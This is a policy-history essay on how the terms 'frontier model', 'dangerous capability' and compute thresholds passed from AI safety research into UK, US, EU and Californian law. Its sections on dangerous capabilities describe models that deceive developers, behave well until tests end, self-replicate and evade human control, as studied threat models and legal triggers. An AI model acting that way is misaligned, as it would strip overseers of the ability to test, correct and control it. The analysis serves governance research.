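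New York's original rule on distilled models was an attempt to regulate by capability rather than computation, since a distilled model can do much of what the larger model can at a fraction of the cost. Removing the rule made it easier to comply with both states' laws, but the definition lost one of the few parts that would have covered a cheap, dangerous model. Legislators in New York and Illinois may have copied California's wording for consistency, without sharing a view of what counts as a frontier model.

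In all three states, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The definition doesn't require the model to be dangerous, or even to be among the best. California's lawmakers moved danger to a separate definition, "catastrophic risk", which determines what the largest developers must assess and report. The state definitions keep the category "foundation model", which the July paper used and the British government dropped.

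The three kinds of definition would treat an ageing model differently. Suppose a model is the best in the world in 2026 and mediocre by 2030. Under the British definition, it would no longer be a frontier model, because other models have overtaken it. Under the July paper's definition, it would remain one as long as it could do severe harm, which might change if society's defences improved. Under the state laws, it would remain one unless legislators changed the threshold, because the amount of computation that went into it can't change.

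Suppose a developer in 2030 uses an efficient method to train a model with little computation. The model can help somebody build a weapon but is otherwise well behind the leading models. Only the July paper's definition would cover it.

### The case against the term

Stilgoe objected mainly to who decides what governments discuss. He wrote that the risks on the summit's agenda were "mostly imaginary" and that ministers should talk about people's actual hopes and fears for AI. Nerlich also quotes Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics, who had argued that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from proven problems, such as inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing and job interviews.

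Stilgoe is mistaken about the coinage, but the history of the wording gives him some support. The government's final definition follows a text that four AI companies published together. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* also describes workshops in the summer of 2023 on how regulation should define "frontier AI", with staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors. The other participants included academics, civil society groups and people sceptical of regulating frontier AI at all.

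In their post, GovAI's authors wrote that having company co-authors brings special expertise but naturally raises concerns about bias, and they called this suspicion "healthy". The paper's proposal that governments regulate its authors' employers, perhaps to the point of requiring a licence, is weaker evidence of independence from industry than it first appears, because a licence can protect established companies from new competitors. The paper itself lists the centralisation of power among the possible harms of licensing.

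Shared wording also can't show that the companies chose the summit's subject. A government that had already decided to hold a meeting about the most advanced models would still need a definition, and the Forum's was short, recent and acceptable to the companies it wanted there.

The objection that the risks are imaginary has held up less well. Sexton (2026) notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that by May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models because they were so effective at cyber offence and defence. Selected organisations got access first so that they could patch their systems. This is good evidence that at least one of the dangers the July paper expected was real, but it is not evidence about the extinction scenarios that Sharkey had in mind.

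Gina Helfrich made a more detailed case in *The harms of terminology*, a 2024 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*. She argues that people worried about existential risk promoted the term "frontier AI" to direct attention to their own concerns, and that it gives a flattering new name to large generative models that already cause psychological, social and environmental harm. The word "frontier" also recalls colonial settlement, and she thinks it reinforces an unequal relationship between a few Western companies and people in poorer countries who are likely to suffer from their products.

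Helfrich dates the term to mid-2023. Nerlich's examples contradict this, but the error matters little to Helfrich's argument because the meaning she objects to does date from then. The early Chinese uses are more of a problem for the argument about colonialism, since they suggest that "frontier" can also be a routine word for advanced research. Still, Nerlich herself connects the adjective with American myths of the Wild West and *Star Trek*. She compares the term to the duck-rabbit drawing because it can suggest pioneering work or existential danger, depending on the reader. That ambiguity may have helped the term spread, since a minister could use it to promise growth and warn of catastrophe in the same speech.

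Helfrich's argument about attention is the most important one for policy, and the British summit gives it some support. The government's introduction left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and domestic processes, though it said this was "not to minimise" them. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that frontier regulation should be one part of a broader programme, and that governments should deal urgently with the harms of existing systems. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, recommends "frontier AI" for the most advanced models of the moment but warns against looking only at them.

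It is hard to test whether the term has crowded out other concerns. The Center for Data Innovation points out that rules on discrimination, surveillance and the misuse of data are in separate laws, and gives examples from Colorado, Illinois and California. Illinois and California have also legislated on frontier models, so the term has not prevented them from acting on everyday harms. But they might have acted sooner or more strictly if nobody had been talking about frontier models.

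### Whether the legal definition should move

By 2026 the dispute in the United States was more about the fixed threshold used to define "frontier model" than about the term itself. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that the states' definition has no strong technical basis and will soon cover far too many models. It cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The think tank wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with companies.

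Sexton, of the centre-left think tank Third Way, reaches a similar conclusion through slightly different reasoning. He accepts training compute as a workable stand-in for now, but wants definitions that officials can change as capabilities develop. He would give that power to the federal government, because developers release models across state and national borders. Both writers point to the EU, where the Commission can already amend its thresholds. California requires only a yearly review.

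Supporters of a moving definition can disagree about which way it should move. Suppose training methods improve so that the computation needed to reach a given level of danger halves each year. A regulator who wants to cover every model at that level must keep lowering the threshold, and the law will apply to more models each year. Anderljung and colleagues suggested something like this in an appendix, with a threshold that would fall by formula. But a regulator who wants to cover only the few leading models must keep raising the threshold as their developers use more computation.

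The Center for Data Innovation seems to want both a definition based on the capabilities that create the risk and a category that stays small. These aims conflict if 200 models can eventually do what worried legislators in 2026. A definition based on danger would have to include all of them. A definition based on rank would keep the category small, but it would release most of those models from the rules just as the danger became widespread.

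The July paper's appendix contains another option that avoids part of this conflict. Regulators could start from the most capable models that tests have shown to be safe, and apply the rules only to models they expect to be more capable than those. The category would then shrink as evidence of safety accumulated, however many models there were. But it is difficult to predict which new models will be more capable. A developer might use less computation than a rival but a better algorithm or data, and regulators might need confidential information to judge the result.

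A fixed number is easier to defend on practical grounds. A developer can work out before training whether the law will apply, and a small company or university can be sure that it won't. An agency that can rewrite the definition might also keep extending it, a risk Anderljung and colleagues call "regulatory creep". The companies that the definition would regulate could also push to narrow it, since CAISI would be consulting them. Stilgoe objected to something similar in 2023. Congress could limit both risks by stating in the law whether the definition is meant to track the most dangerous models or the most advanced ones, and leaving CAISI to decide only how to measure them.

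## The term "dangerous capability" and the names that replaced it

Most official definitions of a frontier model leave out danger, so governments need a separate term for the harm such a model might do. Researchers proposed "dangerous capability" in May 2023. Governments mostly chose other terms but kept much of the researchers' list of such capabilities. They also adopted a practice based on that list, in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have one of the capabilities.

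### What a model can do and what it would do

Shevlane and colleagues split the danger from an AI model into two questions. The first is whether the model can cause extreme harm, which testers investigate by looking for dangerous capabilities. The second is whether it has a propensity to use its abilities harmfully, which the paper treats as a question of alignment. For example, a model's ability to keep up a convincing lie is a capability, while its tendency to lie to its own developer is a propensity.

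The researchers used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a war between states. They listed nine capabilities that could contribute to it. Five are ways of gaining power over people or systems: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, and acquiring weapons. A sixth, self-proliferation, is a model's ability to break out of its computer system, earn money, rent computing power and run further AI systems. The other three are long-horizon planning, the ability to build new AI systems, and situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of whether it is being tested. These three mostly make other dangers worse, and the researchers expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities.

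On this view, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. A model that behaves well in tests still counts as highly dangerous, although strong safeguards and strong evidence of alignment could justify releasing it. The caution makes sense because a model's propensity to cause harm is much harder to test than its capabilities. A model with situational awareness could behave well until the tests were over.

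The weakness of the approach is that a capability measured in a test may not lead to harm. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of AI agents that can run commands on a computer, criticizes earlier evaluations for examining isolated capabilities in scenarios that researchers had designed. Shevlane and colleagues accepted part of this point. For example, risk also depends on how well society can resist an attack, which no test of a model can measure.

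### Seven official lists

Three official texts with such lists came out within six days in the autumn of 2023. On 27 October the UK government published guidance for AI companies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It defines dangerous capabilities as abilities to cause "significant harm" through misuse or accident, a lower bar than the researchers' "extreme".

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October, lists capabilities in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" is an old export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, defines such a model as one trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, that works in a wide range of contexts. It has at least tens of billions of parameters,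 the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. It must also perform very well, or be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. The words "such as" before them leave the list open.

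The Bletchley Declaration followed on 1 November. The same month, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out what the new AI Safety Institute (AISI) would test for. In May 2024, companies made their commitments at Seoul and ministers agreed a separate statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). California's SB 53 came last. The table compares all seven with the original paper.

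| Text | Its term | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Evading human control | Persuasion or disinformation | What the list is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Persuasion | Advice on testing |
| British guidance, October 2023 | Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "controllability" | Manipulation | Suggestions to companies |
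| US executive order, October 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the definition | Companies must report to government |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Potentially harmful capabilities" | "Biotechnology" | "Cybersecurity" | "Issues of control" | Disinformation | Promises to cooperate |
| AISI's plan, November 2023 | "Dual-use capabilities" and "loss of control" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | The institute's own tests |
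| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "Severe risks" | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Companies set their own thresholds |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Capabilities that "could pose severe risks" | Yes | No | Yes | Manipulation, as a way to evade oversight | Work on shared thresholds |
| SB 53, September 2025 | "Catastrophic risk" | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | Legal duties |

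The Seoul companies promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable", but AGORA's copy of the commitments names no particular hazard, so a company could keep its promise without setting a threshold for evasion of control. Every official list that does name hazards includes both biological danger and loss of control in some form.

Persuasion gained the least recognition as a dangerous capability in the United States. The opening section of Biden's order lists disinformation, along with fraud and bias, among the societal harms that irresponsible use of AI could make worse, and separate provisions cover labelling AI-generated content. The order thus treats the danger of disinformation as coming from how people use AI rather than from what a model can do. AISI, by contrast, planned to test models for persuasion and for help with large-scale disinformation campaigns.

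No drafting record explains the difference. SB 53's scope may be enough to account for it there, because the act covers only mass casualties or very large losses from a single incident. Persuasion usually works slowly and through many people's choices, so it would rarely meet that test. American drafters may also have wanted to avoid rules that touch on political speech.

The "ingredient" capabilities nearly disappeared too. None of the official lists includes political strategy, long-horizon planning or situational awareness, though AISI did say it might track the use of AI to create more powerful systems. Their absence is probably weak evidence of what anyone believed, since a legislator would find it much easier to explain to voters why a law mentions nerve gas than why it mentions planning.

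### How California's bill lost the phrase

SB 53 contained the words "dangerous capability" until late in its passage. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) considered in July gave the term a four-part definition: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; committing certain serious crimes with limited human intervention; and evading the control of the developer or user. A "catastrophic risk" had to involve one of the four.

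By September the bill no longer had a separate definition. In its second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and described it as collapsing one definition into the other. The contents also changed. The July text covered a model that helped a person carry out a cyberattack, while the final text covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model to plan an attack on a power grid and directed each step, the July definition would have applied, but the final cyberattack clause would not.

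The final text also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. Evading control stayed almost exactly as it was.

The amount of harm required, by contrast, has fallen. According to *ANCHOR*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined catastrophic risk by examples such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. California's July draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the act requires more than 50. The model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. The idea started with disasters on the scale of war and now covers something closer to a large industrial accident. The law therefore covers smaller harms than its sources did, although it is narrower on cyberattacks.

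### From scaling policies to required frameworks

The researchers wanted test results to affect decisions, so they proposed that a developer test smaller models before training a large one, keep testing during training, and delay or pause if the results were bad enough. ARC Evals, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Jade Leung of OpenAI, a co-author of the paper, had co-organised a workshop on dangerous capability evaluations in February 2023.

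In a scaling policy, a company commits to this workflow in advance. It names a capability that would worry it, describes how it will test for that capability, and states which safeguards must be in place before it goes further. Anthropic published its policy in 2023, the same year METR (formerly ARC Evals) published a framework for such policies.

British officials adopted the practice quickly and added the word "capability" to its name. In September 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies, and the UK government listed nine areas for them to cover, starting with "responsible capability scaling". Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta replied by 27 October. The government's announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, called the practice a new framework that several companies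 were already putting into action. Officials had therefore taken up an existing practice and used the government's standing to ask other companies for it.

The guidance recommended thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. Because tests are imprecise, it suggested lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a company would act before a model reached the level that worried it. It also advised companies to prepare customers for possibly losing access to a model. But the guidance was explicitly not mandatory, and the UK government described it as a "potential menu".

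Companies then promised, in the Seoul commitments, to publish frameworks of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later compared twelve of them, from companies including Meta, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, and listed capability thresholds first among the elements they share. Once a dozen companies had such policies, a legislature could base a requirement on existing practice.

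California did that in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The largest developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The idea of a dangerous capability is central to this duty, although the phrase itself no longer appears.

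| | Who sets the thresholds | What happens if safeguards are inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| British guidance, 2023 | The company, after consulting others | It should be prepared to pause |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The company, with input from others | It promises not to develop or deploy the model |
| SB 53, 2025 | The company | It must follow its own published framework |

As the right-hand column shows, legislators left out of SB 53 any rule that a developer must stop. The law requires a large developer to comply with whatever framework it has published, so a company could be fined for carrying on only if it had promised to pause. That gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. However, a company that weakened its framework would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

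Three advocacy organisations, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill. Anthropic supported it, while trade associations opposed it or asked for amendments. This split also complicates any claim that the safety researchers won the rule from a reluctant industry. A company that already has a framework loses little when the law requires one, and may gain if its rivals have to catch up. Anthropic could have supported the bill for that reason, because it believed in the danger, or both.

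### What a search for the phrase would miss

A search of official texts for "dangerous capabilities" would find the British guidance and its accompanying press release, neither of which was binding. It would miss the Bletchley Declaration and the definition in Biden's order, which refers to "unsafe capabilities". It would find the July draft of SB 53 but not the act, so a reader might conclude that California had abandoned the idea during the months when it became law.

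The UK AISI's publications would be especially confusing to search because their wording varies. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* uses both "potentially harmful capabilities" and "safety-relevant capabilities". On its first anniversary, the institute described its work as measuring "potentially dangerous AI capabilities", which an exact search for "dangerous capabilities" would also miss because "AI" comes between the two words. Researchers continued to use the phrase "dangerous capabilities", and *ANCHOR* was still using it in 2026.

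Comparing the lists item by item, as in the table above, solves this problem, but the investigator then has to decide whether "biotechnology" means biological weapons and whether "issues of control" means a model that escapes. The more loosely she matches terms, the easier it becomes to find the researchers' influence in any document about the risks of technology. She needs at least one item distinctive enough that officials would be unlikely to write it on their own.

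"Autonomous replication and adaptation" is the best candidate. ARC Evals proposed the term in July 2023, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which set out the term, defines it as an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges "in the wild". The researchers built four simple agents from language models and tested them on 12 relevant tasks. The agents completed only the easiest, but the researchers did not think this ruled out success by the next generation of models.

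The same four words appear in the British guidance that October and in the Seoul ministers' statement the following May. Two officials are unlikely to have invented them separately. The British guidance also lists the Alignment Research Center among its contributors, so the wording could have reached the guidance through the Center.

The meaning of the phrase shifted, however, as it moved into policy documents. ARC Evals used it for a cluster of abilities. The British guidance instead gives it as an example of a problem with "controllability", which it defines as a *propensity* to act in ways that neither users nor developers want. A footnote adds that others call this alignment. At Seoul, ministers were concerned with replication "without explicit human approval or permission". AISI's plan breaks the phrase up and describes the model as adapting "to human attempts to intervene", rather than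 to challenges in general. Each version is a little more about disobedience than the last. The name survived while some of the content changed, the reverse of what happened with "dangerous capability".

### Would security officials have written the same lists?

Governments worried about weapons and cyberattacks long before anyone tested AI chatbots. Perhaps security officials added AI to their list of things that could worsen these threats, and would have done so even if AI safety researchers had published nothing.

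Biden's order required new rules on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services, and he based them on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that dated from April 2015. The order also required the Department of Energy to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The Seoul ministers followed their sentence on chemical and biological weapons with a reminder of the existing treaties against them. The UK AISI has partnerships with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and what it calls "the national security community".

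We would therefore expect weapons and cyberattack to appear on these lists whether or not the researchers had any influence, so their presence is weak evidence of influence at best. The wording is slightly more useful. The American definition and one of the examples in *Frontier AI Regulation* both describe *non-experts* who design weapons. But specialists in biological weapons could have raised the same worry independently.

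The order's third example, a model that evades human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation", distinguishes between the accounts much better. Security officials normally ask who might get hold of a weapon, and seldom whether it will deceive its owner, but AI safety researchers had been writing about that possibility for years. *Frontier AI Regulation* had linked evasion of control with deception three months before the order.

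The item is an imperfect test. Computer worms copy themselves between machines, so a cybersecurity specialist might well have asked companies to report on "self-replication or propagation", as the order does in its interim list of tests. Diplomats have argued about human control of autonomous weapons, and films about rebellious machines are widely known. But none of these sources would readily supply the idea of a model that deceives the people supervising it, or the phrase from ARC Evals.

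The negotiators' cuts also suggest that the lists did not come from fear of familiar threats, which should have made cyberattack one of the last items to go. The Seoul ministers left it out and gave a full paragraph to models that evade oversight. California's legislators narrowed the cyberattack item and kept evasion of control. They also kept a duty to assess the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight, and a duty to report a model that deceives its developer outside a test, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Few voters will ever hear of these clauses, which have no obvious use except to someone who takes loss of control seriously.

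There is a less flattering explanation for the Californian pattern. Models already help people write malicious code, so a rule about assistance with cyberattacks could have affected companies immediately. Evasion of control may have seemed remote, and the item may have survived only because nobody thought it worth opposing.

A later American text supports the view that security concerns alone produce a different list. President Trump's order of June 2026 defines its "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) leaves the decision on each model to the director of the National Security Agency. But the cyber threat from AI was much more obvious by then than it had been in 2023, so the president's advisers were not the only thing that had changed between the two orders.

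The lists probably had two sources. Security officials would have worried about weapons and cyberattacks anyway, while the concern about loss of control came from AI safety research. The researchers probably also linked the two with the idea of testing a general-purpose model for all these abilities before anyone misuses it.

That shows where the idea came from, but not whether officials believed it or accepted it because people kept pressing for it. In Britain, officials had close ties to the idea's advocates. The guidance thanks the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which both employed people who co-wrote the May paper. It also thanks bodies with other priorities, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the British Computer Society. Officials showed the text to the AI companies before publishing it. Jade Leung joined the British government's AI safety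 team that same month and, according to the UK AISI, later became the institute's chief technology officer. She is a clear example of someone who carried the idea into government, since the May paper records what she thought before she took the post. But she joined too late to be the reason officials asked companies about capability scaling in September.

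## Compute thresholds from research proposals to law

Nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities before it exists, so researchers proposed using training compute to identify potentially dangerous models early. By 2024 the United States had adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the European Union had adopted one of 10^25.

The two thresholds are such round numbers that finding the same figure in a research proposal and a law proves little about influence, even though exact numbers should be the easiest kind of idea to trace. What people later did with the figures is more informative.

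### Why researchers chose compute

Training a large model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so developers plan the compute for each run carefully. Anderljung and colleagues saw several advantages in a compute threshold. It is simple and objective, and a company can apply it before training starts. Compute is also expensive, so a developer that uses a lot of it can probably afford to comply. Outsiders can check it too, at least in principle, because chips are physical objects. Yonadav Shavit, one of the paper's authors, had proposed earlier in 2023 that governments monitor chips to verify compliance with rules on large training runs.

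Compute thresholds are useful only if compute is related to danger. The two are loosely related, through capability. A language model's loss, roughly its error rate at predicting the next word, falls steadily as developers use more compute. But Anderljung and colleagues warn in an appendix that loss doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do a particular task. Larger models do worse on some tasks, and on others performance seems to jump.

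Sceptics reply that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its reliability on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from about 11% to 60%. The underlying skill has improved smoothly, but the all-or-nothing score makes the change look abrupt. The paper argues in response that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. People need to know how often a self-driving car crashes, for instance. A dangerous ability could therefore appear over a fairly narrow range of compute, and nobody can say beforehand where that range is.

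The researchers' threshold marks where regulators should start examining models, and they did not claim that models become dangerous at that amount of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, adds that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet observed. If that is right, a rule that applied only once there was evidence of danger would take effect too late.

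### How to estimate a model's compute

For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. *Transformers Math 101*, a guide from the open-model research group EleutherAI, traces the formula to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. The 6 comes from two stages of training. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds another four.

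A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would be close to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Multiplying the two numbers gives 6 × 10^24, and multiplying by 6 gives a training compute of 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is well above the European threshold but only about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would reach the European threshold with about 4 trillion training tokens and the American one with about 42 trillion.

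The formula counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Many developers now build models that divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. If a model of the same total size used only 40 billion parameters per token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. A model's advertised size can therefore be a poor guide to whether it crosses a legal threshold.

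In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* how much a training run at each threshold would cost. He assumed that a developer rented Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour and got 40% of their theoretical speed. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. He added 50% for bugs and failed attempts, which brought the total to about $104 million, compared with $10.4 million for 10^25. On the same assumptions, the example model would cost a little under $40 million.

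He concluded that very few companies had probably spent $100 million on one training run, while many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French company Mistral was one of the many. He predicted that the European threshold would catch far more companies and models than its drafters expected.

### Where 10^26 came from

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 does not explain its figure of 10^26. The obvious candidate for a source is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper whose revised version mentions the figure three times. A footnote describes 10^26 as perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model. The appendix on definitions uses it as an example of a threshold, and again as an example of a level below which regulators could exempt every model, so that universities and small developers would know the rules did not apply to them.

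The revised version is dated 7 November, eight days after the order, so if the authors added the figure during the revision, they could have taken it from the order. But they present 10^26 as their own example and support it with estimates of how much compute existing models had used and what such a run would cost. They don't mention in these passages that the president had just adopted the number, which would be an odd omission if they had taken it from the order. The figure was therefore probably in the paper before the order, and checking the July text would settle the question.

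The paper offered 10^26 as an illustration of the simplest option and made no definite recommendation on how to identify models that might be dangerous. It also described a loophole, in which one developer releases a model just below the threshold and another trains it further. To close it, the paper suggested minimal rules on the open release of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute.

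Other people had asked for much the same boundary without using a number. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. An official who wanted a round-number threshold for the next generation of models would have arrived at 10^26 without the paper.

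### Where 10^25 came from

The same estimate also helps explain the European figure. After negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023, the European Commission said in its published questions and answers that the 10^25 threshold captured the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. That explanation covers the threshold's purpose, but not who proposed it or which alternatives the negotiators rejected.

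The two governments may therefore have been using the same idea for different purposes. If the best existing model used about 2 × 10^25 operations, 10^25 is the nearest power of ten below it and 10^26 the nearest above. The Europeans wanted to put duties on the leading models already on sale. The Americans set a reporting threshold that probably no existing model had reached, so it would apply to the next generation. On this reading, the tenfold difference is weak evidence that the Europeans were more worried about AI, because it may only show that they wanted the rules to start with current models.

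*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) advised the Commission's research service on how to use thresholds under the Act. It came out after the Act was law, so it cannot have influenced the original choice of 10^25, but it could still affect how the Commission revises the figure. One of the study's four authors is Lennart Heim, among the best-known defenders of compute thresholds, so it is good evidence that supporters of thresholds had a channel to the Commission.

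### How much a shared number proves

Suppose an American drafter who had read *Frontier AI Regulation* would have a 90% chance of choosing 10^26, and a drafter who had never seen it would have a 60% chance of choosing the same figure because it was the first power of ten above the training compute of the largest models. An investigator who starts with 50% confidence that the drafter borrowed the number should raise it only to 60% when she finds the match. If both texts had instead used 4.3 × 10^25, which an independent drafter might choose one time in a thousand, the same calculation would raise her confidence above 99%.

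Legislators could also have arrived at 10^26 independently by starting from cost. Clark estimated that a training run of that size cost about $100 million in 2023, as did Anderljung and colleagues. A legislator who had never heard of floating-point operations might well have picked $100 million as the point at which a project becomes large enough to regulate. The first version of New York's law used that amount alongside the compute figure.

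The wording of a threshold can be much better evidence of its source than the number. Biden's order applied to models trained "using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point ...". The definition in SB 53, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces, repeats that phrase exactly. The researchers had written only of floating-point operations. Integer operations, which use whole numbers, are an unusual addition, and two drafters are unlikely to have chosen the same 13 words by chance. California's wording almost certainly came from the order, either directly or through another bill.

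There is good evidence that the states took the threshold from the order, but it is only plausible that the order took it from the paper. The copying continued after President Trump revoked the order. Newsom signed SB 53 eight months later, and legislators in New York and Illinois then adopted California's definition.

### The dispute of 2024

Once the thresholds were in official texts, researchers argued about whether they belonged there. Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI published the fullest defence in May 2024. They argued that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for finding the general-purpose models that deserved a closer look, because it correlated with capability and risk, developers could measure it early, and outsiders could verify it. They added that no other proposed measure had all of these advantages.

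Heim and Koessler also called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They wanted governments to use it only as an initial filter, to decide which developers must notify the authorities and test their models. The test results, rather than compute, would then determine what precautions a developer had to take.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism two months later. Her name is on the author list of *Frontier AI Regulation*, though the paper carries a notice that authors do not necessarily endorse all of its claims. She argued that existing thresholds were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Setting a fixed number meant assuming that people could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. Developers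 could also improve a model after training, for example by giving it more time to reason or letting it use tools, without increasing its training compute. If governments used thresholds at all, she wanted them to change with the technology and be combined with other measures of risk.

Neither side thought that compute measured danger directly. They disagreed mainly over whether it was good enough as a rough filter, and the answer depends on which kind of error it makes. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork and testing, and the tests then show that the model is harmless. Heim and Koessler's two-stage design handles that error well, but it does not catch a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody is required to test it.

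After Newsom questioned compute thresholds in his veto of SB 1047, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, defended them on different grounds, as the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. Without an easy test of size, a legislature that wants to regulate powerful models has to make every developer show that its model is not one of them. This is a good argument for thresholds as a way to spare small developers, but a threshold could do that perfectly and still miss dangerous models.

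*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional, another policy newsletter, predicted that the filter would fail for both developers with little compute and the largest developers. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies were short of chips, so they had good reason to find ways to do more with less compute. They also published many of their methods, which the largest developers could then use. Those developers might also want to use less compute because a model below the threshold would avoid extra scrutiny.

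The prediction about efficiency is the stronger of the two. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that required 10^26 operations in late 2023 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later and less than 4 × 10^24 a year after that. By then a developer could match its abilities while staying below both the American and the European thresholds.

Forecasters mostly expected the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would be above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. They estimated that a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. A fixed threshold can have both problems at once, covering many large but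 unremarkable models while missing an efficient one that is dangerous.

### The threshold in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, which had supported SB 53 and its 10^26 threshold, proposed a federal law with a threshold one-tenth as high. The rules in its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

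SB 53 uses revenue only to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. Under the second condition in Anthropic's plan, a small company would have no obligations, however much compute it used. But the spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing, which California's revenue test would treat as a small developer. The table shows how the example model of 3.6 × 10^25 operations would fare under each text.

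| Text | Compute threshold | Is the example model above it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | No, unless its data were mainly biological |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Yes |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, a 2025 export rule | 10^26 | No |
| California, New York and Illinois, 2025–26 | 10^26 | No |
| Anthropic's proposal, 2026 | 10^25, plus the revenue or spending test | Yes, but the rules apply only if its developer is large enough |

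Anthropic also wrote that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. Until then, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces the plan, gives a recent example of what worried the company. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

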